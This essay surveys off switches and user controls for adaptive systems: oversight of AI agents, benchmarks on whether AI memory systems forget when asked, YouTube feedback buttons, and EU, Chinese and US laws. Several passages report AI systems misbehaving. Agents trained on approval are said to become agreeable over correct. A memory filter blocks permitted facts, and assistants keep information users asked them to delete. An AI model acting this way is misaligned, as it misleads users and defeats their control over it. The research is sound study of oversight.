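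*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people become less able to oversee an agent the more they use it. People who repeatedly approve an agent's actions pay less attention to each one, and people who stop doing the task themselves lose the skills they need to judge the agent's work. The paper draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "irony of automation", in which operators become less prepared to take over as the machine does more.

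The first of three objections the paper answers is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for people to assess, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while it continues to work. This difference is real, but it does not show that people cannot learn new ways to supervise agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers already begin supervising while they configure the agent and plan its work, before there is anything to stop.

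The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these tools are necessary, but say that tired people may not read them and that a fluent explanation can make a bad action look sensible. The third objection is that better-aligned agents, which reliably do what people want, will make supervision unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that agents are this reliable, and that training on people's approval can reward agents for being agreeable instead of correct.

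The case for designing around human attention is strong, but there is less direct evidence that supervising agents causes a lasting loss of ability. Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on studies of other automation and other uses of AI, and on people's accounts of their own experience. A stronger test would follow supervisors for months and check whether they catch fewer planted errors than similar people who still do the task themselves.

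### What people need besides a switch

People need to see more than whether the system is on or off. The travel agent should show what it is doing, what it has completed and what it can still reverse, such as "flight paid, hotel not booked, free cancellation until 6 pm". The display should also show what triggered an automatic change, because the Lion Air crew could see the aircraft's movements without knowing what caused them.

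Users also need to know what will happen after they press stop. An assistant that stops adapting can return to its standard answers. A pilot needs a manual control that works at the speeds and under the forces likely in an emergency. An agent could halt by default, keep existing bookings and list the unfinished steps. It should ask separately whether to undo completed steps, since cancelling bookings automatically might cost more than the mistake.

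A gradual handover gives people time to understand the situation before they take full control. The backup steering in the driving simulator described earlier did this by waiting until the driver was watching the road again. But a harmful action should stop immediately. The travel agent could block all new payments at once while still watching for the airline's confirmation. Griffiths and colleagues tested only a complete return to manual control and recommend studying partial handovers, so it is not yet clear how much a gradual handover would shorten the delay they found.

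People who may have to take over need regular practice without the adaptation. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this for people who supervise agents. Such practice would be excessive for someone whose assistant only shortens answers, but reasonable for a pilot or an employee who approves an agent's payments. It should also include the confusion of a real failure. For example, a crew rehearsing the cut-out should also face false warnings about speed and altitude, because these may make a real failure harder to handle.

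## Whether the controls do what they say

A pause button can leave part of the adaptation running even when it responds to every press. Users can rarely tell, because an assistant that has stopped using its memory of them replies much as usual. Control is effective when pressing the button changes the system's behaviour as labelled. The feeling of control is only the user's belief that this happens. The TaskVM trials showed that people can feel more in control without intervening more successfully.

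### Measuring what a switch stops

An obvious test is to count how often personal details shape an assistant's replies while memory is off. That number is hard to interpret alone, because an assistant can suggest a vegetarian recipe to a vegetarian by chance. The tester should ask the same questions with memory on, and again on a fresh account that has never stored anything. A simple measure, proposed here and not taken from the research literature, combines the three rates:

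*E* = 1 − (off − fresh)/(on − fresh)

*E* is the share of the adaptation that the switch removes. It is 100% if an account with memory off behaves like a fresh one, and 0% if the switch changes nothing. Suppose personal details shape 40% of replies with memory on, 10% with it off and 2% on a fresh account. Memory added 38 percentage points, and 8 remain after the user turns it off, so *E* = 1 − 8/38, or about 79%. With only 100 replies in each condition, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 60% to 95%, so comparing two products would take many more replies.

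The measure treats all details alike, so a switch that hides someone's hobbies but lets a diagnosis through could still score well. It is also unreliable when memory makes little difference, because its denominator is then close to zero. It shows only whether the system has stopped reading the user model. To find out whether the system has also stopped updating the model, the tester has to mention something new while memory is off, turn memory back on and ask about it.

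### Asking an assistant to forget

Researchers at Mozilla and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, tested how well five memory systems follow their users' wishes (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026, *HEAMS*). These systems store and retrieve information for an AI agent. Three are published systems (Mem0, Letta and HippoRAG 2), one is the researchers' own prototype (MilaMem), and one is a simple baseline that puts the most recent history in the prompt.

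The deletion and editing test used 100 invented histories containing chains of related facts. In the last session, the user changed one fact and asked the assistant to forget another. The researchers questioned the assistant before and after this session, and counted a success only if it had also answered correctly beforehand. Without that rule, an assistant with no memory would have passed 94 of the 100 deletion tests.

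In a separate test with 320 scenarios, the user asked what the memory contained about a topic. A language model scored the answer for completeness, sources, and invented or unrelated details.

| Memory system | Deletions that worked | Edits that worked | Score for describing what is stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent history in the prompt | 0% | 0.61% | 84.00% |
| Mem0 | 0% | 2.44% | 80.66% |
| Letta | 19% | 3.66% | 65.90% |
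| HippoRAG 2 | 0% | 3.66% | 81.61% |
| MilaMem | 47% | 3.05% | 82.58% |

The three zeros occurred because nothing in those setups could turn a request in ordinary language into a deletion. HippoRAG 2 deletes a passage only if it receives the exact text. Mem0 can delete a record by its ID, but the test software did not use that feature.

The results for Letta and MilaMem are more informative, because both could act on such requests and still failed more than half the time. MilaMem uses a language model to choose which of ten likely entries the user means, and hides at most five. The test may have made deletion harder, because it saved the assistant's answers from before the request, which could leave another copy of the fact in memory. This can also happen in ordinary use, whenever someone asks an assistant about something it remembers.

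The researchers tested edits by asking about facts that depended on the one the user had changed, not about the changed fact itself. Suppose a user's train line depends on where they work, and they tell the assistant about a new workplace. The assistant would pass only if it named the new line without hedging or mentioning the old one. The low scores therefore show that corrections rarely spread to related facts, not that the assistant missed the corrections themselves.

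The Bemula benchmark, introduced in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also supports this reading. It includes requests to replace a fact, followed by questions about the new value. With the two stronger language models, every system scored at least 61.9% on these questions. But the old value often remained in storage, and no system scored above 30.5% at resisting attempts to extract it.

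Partial credit inflates the scores for describing what is stored. Only 35% to 58% of the answers met every criterion. An assistant with no memory scored 35% overall, mostly by correctly saying it had nothing on a topic and not revealing unrelated details. Users therefore can't rely on an assistant to list everything it knows about them.

Results on Bemula, which contains 135 requests to forget something across 50 invented conversations, are even more negative. A request passed only if the assistant stopped revealing the information, resisted five kinds of trick question, still knew unrelated facts and, in most cases, could learn a new fact of the same kind. Xie and colleagues tested six memory systems with up to three language models, as well as a setup that put the whole conversation in the prompt. The best combination passed two of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most passed none.

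Such a strict test almost guarantees low scores. A system with a 70% chance of passing each of ten independent checks would pass all ten only 3% of the time. The score for plain forgetting, which excludes the trick questions, is more useful to someone who just wants an assistant to stop mentioning an old job. It ranged from 7.1% to 53.6%.

Some systems failed because a request to forget something did not change what they had stored. The simplest system saved "forget this" as one more message, and SimpleMem condenses each stretch of conversation into notes that it never edits. Others forgot too much. The setup with the highest forgetting score had the whole conversation in its prompt, but it scored only 46.0% on unrelated facts it should have kept. In most of those failures, it replied that it did not have the information.

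### Rules about what to remember

People can also set a rule in advance so they don't have to find and delete entries later. Goel and colleagues tested rules such as "Do not retain the user's health information" on MilaMem. They used 96 short facts and 12 rules that each banned one category. Without enforcement, MilaMem stored everything. When a language model screened each fact before storage, at most 15.63% of the banned facts got through, but the filter also blocked 15.5% of the permitted ones.

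The filter seemed to react to sensitive topics as well as to the rule. When the rule banned a different category, the filter still blocked half of the health facts and 70% of the facts about government identity documents. If someone asks an assistant not to store financial details, it could also fail to store an allergy.

A second filter screened what the agent could see without changing the stored information. In each of 729 tasks, the agent wrote a message to someone who should not receive certain private details. It revealed at least one such detail in 57.61% of tasks with ordinary memory, 31.82% with the filter and 2.88% with no memory. Treating the filter as the switch gives an *E* of about 47%, meaning the filter prevented roughly half of the leaks that memory caused. The share of helpful messages fell from 74.90% to 70.10%.

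Systems with good recall did not always give users good control. HippoRAG 2 had the highest scores on BEAM, a test of memory for long conversations, yet it carried out none of the deletion requests. But Goel and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and they did not compare the language models' scoring with human judgments. Xie and colleagues made that comparison, and people agreed with their model on 98 of 100 items.

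Neither benchmark tested the settings pages of ChatGPT or Claude. Someone who clicks "delete" next to an entry has already identified the record, which removes one of the hardest steps. The results are more relevant to people who type "forget that" into a chat, although commercial products may handle such requests better or worse than the systems tested.

### Why deleted facts survive

Even if a system deletes the right entry, the fact may remain elsewhere in another form. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives examples from three products. ChatGPT repeated a fact right after the user asked it to forget that fact. Microsoft's Copilot referred to a fact the user had removed from its saved memories, because the fact was still in the chat. In Google's Gemini, the user deleted the messages that mentioned Paris, but later replies still revealed the city. These single examples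 do not show how often this happens.

Suppose a user says they live in Paris, and the assistant later recommends a run along the Seine. Deleting the user's message leaves the recommendation, which reveals the city. Limiting the assistant to the last few messages may not help either, because the recommendation can still be among them after the user's message has dropped out, and the assistant can repeat the information in its next reply.

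Ohrimenko uses this to define deletion. If the assistant could see message *m* when it wrote reply *m*′, then *m*′ may contain information from *m*, and so may any reply written with *m*′ in view. Let Dep(*m*) be the set containing *m* and every reply it could have influenced in this way. To delete *m* fully, the system must delete everything in Dep(*m*).

Under this rule, if the assistant always receives the previous exchange, deleting one message means deleting everything after it. Ohrimenko's prototype, DeLLM, limits how much is deleted by giving the language model at most five relevant earlier messages for each reply. It records which messages it gave, so it can later find every reply that depended on a deleted one.

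The table compares DeLLM with an ordinary assistant that has memory and instructions to remove information on request. Both used GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model. The middle columns show how often the model correctly answered questions about facts the user wanted deleted. The last column applies *E* to those rates.

| Facts and system | Before the request | After it | With no memory | *E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
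| Personal facts, ordinary memory | 100% | 98.5% | 1.7% | 2% |
| Personal facts, DeLLM | 100% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 99% |
| Invented authors, ordinary memory | 89% | 95% | 35% | −11% |
| Invented authors, DeLLM | 92.5% | 37.5% | 35% | 96% |

The negative value means that the ordinary assistant answered more questions correctly after the user asked it to forget the answers. Ohrimenko suggests this happened because the request repeated the facts and placed them closer to the questions. The model with no memory still answered 35% of the questions about the authors correctly, so a test needs a fresh account for comparison.

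DeLLM tracks only how messages influence the assistant's replies and does not link the user's messages to each other. If the user had also written "I usually run next to the Seine", that message could remain. DeLLM would also miss the problem in the earlier nut allergy example, where the user chose an Italian restaurant from a list that the false allergy had shortened.

Searching for messages with a similar meaning can catch more of these, but it also removes unrelated ones. In a test with 20 sets of personal facts, this method matched DeLLM's deletion rate only with a very broad search. The share of correct answers about facts the user wanted to keep then fell from 100% to 25.8%.

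Traces can also remain in the model's working memory. As a language model reads a conversation, it calculates sets of numbers for each piece of text and uses them when it writes. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, modified Google's Gemma 3 to record which numbers came from which exchange, so that a deletion request could exclude the numbers from one exchange and keep the rest.

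In one of Ramesh's examples, a user describes three bicycles, later reports buying a fourth, and then asks the assistant to forget the purchase but keep the contact details of a tourist office. The numbers the model uses to represent the contact details may already reflect the purchase, because the purchase was already in the conversation when the model calculated them.

The modified model disclosed fewer deleted answers than a model that was only told to forget them. But an attacker could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never contained the deleted record. The main tests used only eight short, invented records, and two of them failed the initial checks.

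These traces matter most when the information is sensitive. Someone who has pasted in a patient's details by mistake has good reason to want the system to rebuild its memory without that conversation, even if this takes more computation.

### Buttons on recommendation feeds

Researchers have been testing the controls on recommendation feeds for longer. In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Mozilla studied 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension with a button for rejecting recommended YouTube videos. When a volunteer clicked it, the extension sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, or none for a comparison group. The researchers then counted how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

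| Feedback sent to YouTube | Reduction in similar recommendations |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

YouTube replied that its controls deliberately do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints. This is a fair objection to counting the similar videos that remain after someone blocks a single channel, but a weaker defence of "Not interested", which most people would expect to affect more than one video.

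*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024), a later audit by Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick, found a very different result for the same button. The audit used automated accounts that watched many videos on one topic and then tried to remove it from their recommendations. Repeatedly clicking "Not interested" removed 88% of the recommendations on that topic from the home page, more than any other method tested. None of the methods had much effect on the recommendations beside a playing video.

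The two studies are compatible. The automated accounts had one artificial interest and kept clicking the button, whereas Mozilla's volunteers had years of mixed viewing history and clicked when they chose to. The button probably works when someone uses it persistently against a narrow interest, and does little after an occasional click. In a survey of 300 American adults who used YouTube, Liu and colleagues found that 44% did not know the button existed. Neither the automated study nor Mozilla's tested a feed with profiling turned off altogether, which some laws now require.

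Adding more controls would not necessarily help. In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) had ten people compare three sets of controls for building a feed on the social network Bluesky. The participants' experience depended more on whether they could check and fix the results than on how many controls they had.

### Controls that do nothing

People who cannot check whether a control works may be satisfied with one that does not. Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues tested this in *The illusion of control* (2018) with an experimental social media feed. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the results did not match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves, even if the controls acted at random.

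People can also believe a system is adapting to them when it isn't. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), some participants solving word puzzles believed that an adaptive AI was helping them and expected to do better, although nobody received any help. Users who compare an assistant with memory on and off may similarly notice the difference they expect.

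Later work suggests that the placebo effect of feed controls is weaker than it first appeared. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), including Vaccaro, found a much smaller effect than the original study reported. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people, in which having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they wanted. But those experiments used choices such as picking between lottery tickets with equal chances, and people can more easily see that two tickets are equivalent than that a feed setting does nothing.

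The evidence shows that a company cannot use satisfaction to prove that its controls work. The controllers in the study by Rieth and colleagues valued a real switch that they rarely used, and a satisfaction survey alone might not have distinguished it from a dummy. The evidence does not support the idea that every dummy switch will keep people happy.

### What users think the controls do

Many people realise only after sharing something that they don't want an assistant to keep it. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, collected 179 such incidents from 146 users and note that by then it is too late to use a temporary chat. Users can still delete the entry, but earlier research found that they often misunderstand what deletion does.

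Xu and colleagues built Fence, a system that lets people choose categories of information to keep out of memory. By default, Fence doesn't remember information from conversations that touch on those categories. Fifteen people compared it with deleting entries afterwards. They said Fence was easier to use and more trustworthy, and they had a clearer idea of what it would remember. This clarity is a real advantage, but the errors in the MilaMem test show that even a rule people understand can let through information it bans and block information it permits.

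People may not look for memory controls while they are busy with another task. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) watched ten computer science students complete tasks such as summarising documents and writing emails with a simulated version of ChatGPT. The researchers did not tell them the study was about privacy. In the first session, nobody looked for or used the settings for memory or model training, although both were available from the profile icon.

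In the second session, a panel with shortcuts to both settings appeared whenever a student tried to send certain personal details. Eight students noticed or explored the shortcuts and five used at least one, but only two turned off memory. Both were unsure what this would do. One wondered whether the chatbot would also forget the earlier messages in the conversation. The other carried on as if the chatbot would remember those messages, but it did not.

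The simulation partly caused that confusion. Its memory consisted of the last seven messages, and turning memory off left the chatbot with only the latest message. The real ChatGPT can still use earlier messages in the same chat when memory is off, so the second student had the right idea about it. The study is better evidence that the word "memory" is ambiguous than that these students misunderstood ChatGPT. A label such as "Don't use or save memories from other chats. This chat will still work normally" would have answered the first student's question.

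The student who expected the chatbot to remember also opted out of model training on his conversations. After changing both settings, he stopped using the panel to remove personal details from his messages, because he trusted the company's promise not to train on them. In a real chatbot, neither setting stops those details from reaching the company's servers.

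## When the law requires an off switch and when one may be withheld

Companies offer most of the controls described so far voluntarily, so they can change or remove them. Feng and colleagues warn that developers may drop useful controls for convenience, under market pressure or after A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on different users. A legal duty can prevent that, but existing duties cover only some adaptive systems and don't always give an off switch to the person using the system.

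| Law | Who decides | What they can decide | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 27 and 38 | Users of very large platforms and search engines | Whether recommendations use profiling | In force |
| China's recommendation rules, Article 17 | Users | Whether recommendations target them, and which tags describe them | In force since March 2022 |
| China's companion chatbot rules | Users, and parents of minors | When to leave, what to delete, and limits for children | In force since July 2026 |
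| California's SB 976 | Parents of minors | Whether a child gets a personalised feed | A 2025 ruling let most of it take effect during litigation |
| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | Parents of minors | The same, and notifications at night | Takes effect on 25 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person assigned to oversee a high-risk system | Whether to disregard, reverse or stop it | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest |

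### Feeds without profiling

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one option without profiling for each of their recommender systems. Profiling means using personal data to assess someone's interests or behaviour. A company with a chronological home feed must therefore still offer an option without profiling for short videos. DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* also quotes Article 27(3), which entitles users to choose and change their preferred option "at any time" through an easily accessible control.

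Article 38 regulates what the recommendations are based on. Its wording leaves open whether a company may keep updating its profile of someone who has chosen the option without profiling. Guidance from the EDPB (2025), the board of European data protection authorities, goes further and restricts the collection of personal data while that option is active. The board also wants companies to present the options equally, without nudging people towards profiling.

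Article 17 of China's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) gives users some control over the user model by requiring companies to let them choose or delete the tags that describe them. Companies must also offer either recommendations that ignore personal characteristics or a convenient off switch that works immediately. TechNode's *Recommendation algorithms for Chinese apps can now be turned off* (2022) reports that Douyin, Taobao, WeChat and other apps added an off switch when the rules took effect.

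After a user turns off personalisation, the state still influences what they see. Article 11 of the same Chinese rules requires companies to promote content that fits "mainstream value orientations" on front pages and in lists of popular searches.

### Companion chatbots and children's feeds

China's 2026 rules cover chatbots that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, but not work assistants or customer service. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the company must end the session promptly when a user asks to leave, and must not obstruct them by continuing the conversation. Users can also copy and delete their chat history.

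These are controls over the whole service and its records. The rules do not specifically require a way to stop the companion adapting while continuing to use it. The 2022 rules might require one, because they still apply to these companies and define recommendation technology to include generative systems. But regulators wrote Article 17 with recommendations in mind, and it is unclear what a companion would have to stop doing.

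California's SB 976 restricts minors' access to personalised feeds unless a parent consents, according to the court's summary in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Ninth Circuit, 2025). NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, argued that the law violated free speech. Hunton's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Addictive Social Media Feed Ban and Default Privacy Settings* reports that the appeal court left the consent requirement in place and rejected the argument that "addictive feed" was too vague. The court was deciding whether to block the law while the case continued, so its ruling did not end the dispute.

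New York published its final rules in July 2026. Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* explains that they apply where users spend at least 20% of their time on feeds that select posts using stored information about the person or their earlier behaviour. The rules exempt search results and posts that users expressly request. This resembles the distinction between adaptive and adaptable systems. A child can ask for football videos, but the platform needs a parent's consent before it infers that interest and fills the feed with them.

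In both states, the feed starts without personalisation, and a child cannot turn personalisation on without a parent's permission. A child who dislikes it therefore does not have to find a setting to turn it off.

### The AI Act gives the stop button to an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit, and does not create a general right to stop an AI system. The current text, given in European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system can disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

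Under Article 14, an employee who oversees software that ranks job applicants must be able to reject a ranking, but the article does not let applicants switch the ranking off. The overseer's powers apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

The EU has also postponed these duties. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems used in areas such as employment and education, 16 months later than planned. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in products such as toys and medical devices. The EU delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards companies need to demonstrate compliance were not ready.

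An ordinary chat assistant or AI travel agent will usually fall outside the high-risk category. Feng and colleagues propose requiring AI agents to let users interrupt them and take over the task. They compare this to the unsubscribe button that several countries already require in marketing emails. They also suggest that regulation start with the features companies have the least commercial reason to build. By that standard, a control that reduces the data a company collects needs legal protection more than one that makes its product more pleasant to use.

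### A choice that Meta had to remember

Meta already offered chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram before the dispute in Amsterdam. But according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the feed automatically returned to profiled recommendations after the user closed the app. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025 with other European groups. When talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom sued.

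On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to keep a user's choice of feed when they moved to another section or reopened the app. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) sets out the court's reasoning. Selecting the other feed takes a deliberate action, so the judges did not accept that people who merely opened another section had chosen to switch back. They also found that making people choose repeatedly caused "choice fatigue" and infringed their autonomy.

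An off switch that resets each time the app opens gives users a weaker right than a setting that lasts, even if the switch works every time. Someone who opens Instagram ten times a day would have to make the choice 3,650 times a year instead of once. If they forgot one time in ten, they would still get the profiled feed 365 times.

The order also required Meta to make the setting easier to reach in several parts of the apps. Meta argued that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. The court of appeal suspended enforcement until the end of 2025, and Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling. Roughly 4% of users had to wait longer.

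In March 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order against Meta and raised the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million (*Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, 2026). At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach the new maximum after 100 days of non-compliance instead of 50. The appeal judges dealt mainly with urgency and penalties, because Meta had withdrawn its challenge to the finding that it broke the Digital Services Act and said it would contest that finding in full proceedings.

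Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, as Bits of Freedom reported in May. The order covers only users in the Netherlands. Fabbri notes that the European Commission has not published an official interpretation of Article 27(3), so the outcome could influence how other countries apply the article.

The rulings also leave Meta free to make the alternative feed less attractive. Bits of Freedom complained that people who chose it lost essential functions. Fabbri lists this among the arguments the district court accepted, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal noted that Bits of Freedom had made no claim based on it, so the judges had nothing to order. The appeal court rejected a separate complaint that the small downward arrow leading to the other Instagram feed was too obscure, because such arrows commonly open menus.

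A similar dispute has begun over YouTube. In a March 2026 complaint, EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, argued that YouTube's option without profiling was counter-intuitive and hard to reach. EDRi wants Google to stop nudging people back to its preferred settings.

### Speed assistance that returns at each start

European car rules require the kind of reset that the Amsterdam court prohibited. The EU's 2019 General Safety Regulation has required speed assistance in all new cars since July 2024. Drivers can switch it off, but it must come back on the next time they start the car. While it is on, they can still exceed the limit it displays.

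The regulation treats emergency braking and emergency lane-keeping more strictly. Drivers can turn these off only one at a time and through a sequence of actions, and both turn back on the next time the vehicle starts. However, drivers must be able to silence the warning sounds easily without disabling anything else, so people who dislike the noise can keep the protection.

A driver might reasonably complain of choice fatigue too, but the driver's choice differs from a feed reader's in how long it is meant to last and who bears the consequences. Someone who prefers a chronological feed has usually made a lasting choice about how they want to get information, and opening another section doesn't suggest that they have changed their mind. A driver may turn off speed assistance because it misreads a sign on one road, which is a poor reason to leave it off on the next trip. If the driver then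 speeds without noticing, someone else may be hurt, such as a pedestrian.

Meta chose its own reset and benefits when people return to a feed designed to hold their attention, whereas legislators imposed the reset on carmakers to protect road users. This difference removes one reason to be suspicious of the car rule, though it doesn't prove the rule is right. Resetting a car at each start also burdens users less than resetting a feed whenever they move between sections.

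The strongest argument against the car rule is that a bad system annoys drivers without protecting anyone. In the surveys described earlier, many drivers reported turning speed assistance off at least sometimes. If they do so out of habit on every trip, the reset becomes a chore. The reset is a useful safeguard only if enough drivers leave the system on afterwards, which depends on how often the system gets the speed limit wrong.

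### Danger to other people

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that preventing harm to others is the only good reason to restrict a person's freedom against their will. By this argument, people may turn off an adaptive function that protects only themselves. The law may restrict the switch if turning the function off would expose others, who have not agreed to the risk, to a serious danger that the function reliably reduces.

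The best objection to withholding an off switch is that a system people cannot stop may also endanger others. The person present may be the only one who can see that the system has made a mistake. An automatic emergency brake triggered by a shadow can cause a rear-end collision. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew saved the same aircraft by disconnecting its automatic trim. Without a switch, people would also remain responsible for outcomes they could not change.

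This objection rules out a system with no override, but not necessarily one with a temporary off switch. Drivers should always be able to overrule a single action, such as a steering correction towards a cyclist, but the law can still prevent them from turning the whole function off permanently. The stronger the evidence that a function prevents harm to others, the more inconvenience the law can impose on people who want it off.

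Protecting other people is a weak reason to withhold an off switch for most adaptive behaviour in a chat assistant. Softening its tone or remembering a user's old job does not protect bystanders. A company that cited other people's safety as its reason for not letting users turn such behaviour off would have to show who was in danger and how the adaptation protected them.

### Protecting a user in a crisis

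Some companies keep a safety function running to protect the user. OpenAI allows ChatGPT to use some earlier context for safety and security in rare, high-risk cases, even when a user has turned off memory and personalisation. For example, a question about how much of a medicine is dangerous may seem routine on its own, but alarming if the user talked about suicide the day before.

The argument for keeping such a function on is that a person in a crisis may be temporarily unable to judge what they need, and the harm may be irreversible. They might also have turned memory off months earlier for an unrelated reason. If earlier context substantially improves the chance of recognising the danger, using it could save a life with little harm to everyone else.

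But some people turn memory off so they can discuss their mental health without it affecting later conversations. The exception is most intrusive for some of the people it is meant to help, who may stop talking about the subject if they learn that the switch doesn't fully apply to it.

False alarms add to this problem. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves a real emergency. A detector that catches 90% of these emergencies and wrongly flags one in 1,000 other conversations would produce about 11 false alarms for every emergency it caught. Whether that is acceptable depends on the response to each alarm. Showing a helpline number unnecessarily is a minor irritation, but calling a relative unnecessarily could reveal a secret or put someone at risk from an abusive family.

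China's companion rules require a company to generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help when the user shows extreme emotions. If the user's life appears to be in danger, the company must intervene and promptly contact their guardian or emergency contact. The user can still leave the conversation. The rules do not specify how the right to leave fits with the duty to intervene in a crisis, but a company can satisfy both by ending the chat and calling the guardian or emergency contact.

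A safety exception to the memory switch is justified if it is narrow and people know about it before it applies to them. A company should explain the exception beside the switch, and should not use the context it draws on for safety to personalise ordinary answers. OpenAI discloses its exception, but its memory help page does not define a high-risk situation or specify how far back the context goes. Outside testers could check the limits by staging both crises and ordinary conversations on accounts with memory off.

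Companies also protect users by refusing to turn some functions on. Anthropic does not let Claude save government identity numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status to memory, even if the user asks. This restriction is easier to defend than a safety function that users cannot turn off, because the system stores less information and users can still type it in when they need it.

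### Holding people to an earlier choice

People sometimes want technology to hold them to an earlier decision. Someone might block a personalised feed after 10 pm, or ask an assistant to keep reminding them about their medicine even if they later tell it to stop. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus makes a similar arrangement so that he can hear the Sirens without steering his ship towards them. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release.

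The argument for withholding an immediate off switch is that people can foresee moments when they will act against their own plans. If they make a rule while calm and informed, holding them to it respects their choice. An immediate off switch would defeat the rule's purpose, because they would press it at the moments the rule was made for.

Experiments suggest that people want to limit their own future app use and that such limits can help. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 American smartphone users. Giving people a tool to limit their future use of chosen apps reduced their time on social media and similar apps by about 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Some participants could postpone their limits after a short delay, so even imperfect limits seem to help.

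A user's earlier decision is not necessarily wiser than a later wish to change it, because the user may know more by then. Someone who blocked a feed to avoid distraction may need it during a flood, and a doctor may have changed a user's medicine since the user asked for reminders. A company might also treat a box ticked during sign-up as the user's promise to keep an adaptation running.

These problems are reasons to limit the commitment. The user should set it up separately, choose when it expires, and be able to cancel it in an emergency. For most purposes, delaying a change is better than refusing it. If turning the feed back on takes effect the next morning, a passing impulse will usually have gone, while someone who has really changed their mind waits only one night. For the medicine reminder, the user needs to be able to cancel immediately when a prescription changes, because continuing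 to take the old dose could be dangerous.

Gambling sites use a stricter version. People in Britain can use a scheme called GAMSTOP to exclude themselves from all licensed online gambling for at least six months, and they cannot cancel before the period ends. That is reasonable when a relapse can cost someone their savings and exclusion takes away little they need. Locking an assistant's memory setting for that long would be hard to justify, because people can have reason to want privacy at any time.

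### Parents, employers and workspace owners

Someone other than the user may control the switch. In ChatGPT, a parent or guardian can manage some memory controls on a linked teenager's account. China's rules require companion services to let parents receive safety alerts, see summaries of a child's use, block particular characters and limit spending. The rules also prohibit companies from offering minors virtual partners or family members, even if a parent agrees.

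Parents have a good claim to decide for young children, who cannot judge what a system does with their information. The claim weakens as children grow up, and it can fail if the parent is the problem. A teenager who asks a chatbot about abuse at home may be in danger if a parent receives an alert. Limits on time or spending intrude less than alerts and summaries because they do not require parents to see what the child discusses. A sensible rule for memory would let either the parent or the teenager turn it off, but require both to agree to turn it on.

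NetChoice vice president Amy Bos raises another objection to New York's law in *New York’s Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime*, arguing that the state "doesn't need to replace parents". This is a weak objection to the consent rule, because parents can still allow the feed. The loss of privacy is more troubling, because to give children a different default, platforms have to check adults' ages too. New York requires platforms to offer at least one method of checking age that does not involve a government identity document, but they must keep records of the checks, including each user's age status, for at least five years.

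Employers also have reason to restrict adaptation, because an assistant that remembers one client's plans could reveal them in work for another client. OpenAI turns its newer memory system off by default in workspaces for healthcare and other regulated work, and warns staff not to enter protected health information when they use it. Anthropic leaves memory off by default on its Team and Enterprise plans, where owners can make it available but can't require anyone to use it.

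A member's control over memory does not necessarily keep information from the employer. Under the rules Anthropic published in August 2026, owners could not open or edit a member's individual memories, but the organisation's data exports included both those memories and incognito chats. An employee who asked about a health problem in incognito mode would have kept it out of Claude's memory, but the employer could still have obtained the conversation.

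An employer's rule that an adaptation must stay on is harder to justify. A haulage company can insist on emergency braking because its lorries endanger other people. It would need a much better reason to make staff use an assistant that estimates their mood and changes how it speaks to them. Asking for their consent does not solve the problem, since they may agree only because they think refusing could get them fired. If the employer also holds staff responsible for what the assistant writes, staff should at least be able to reject its changes and work without them.
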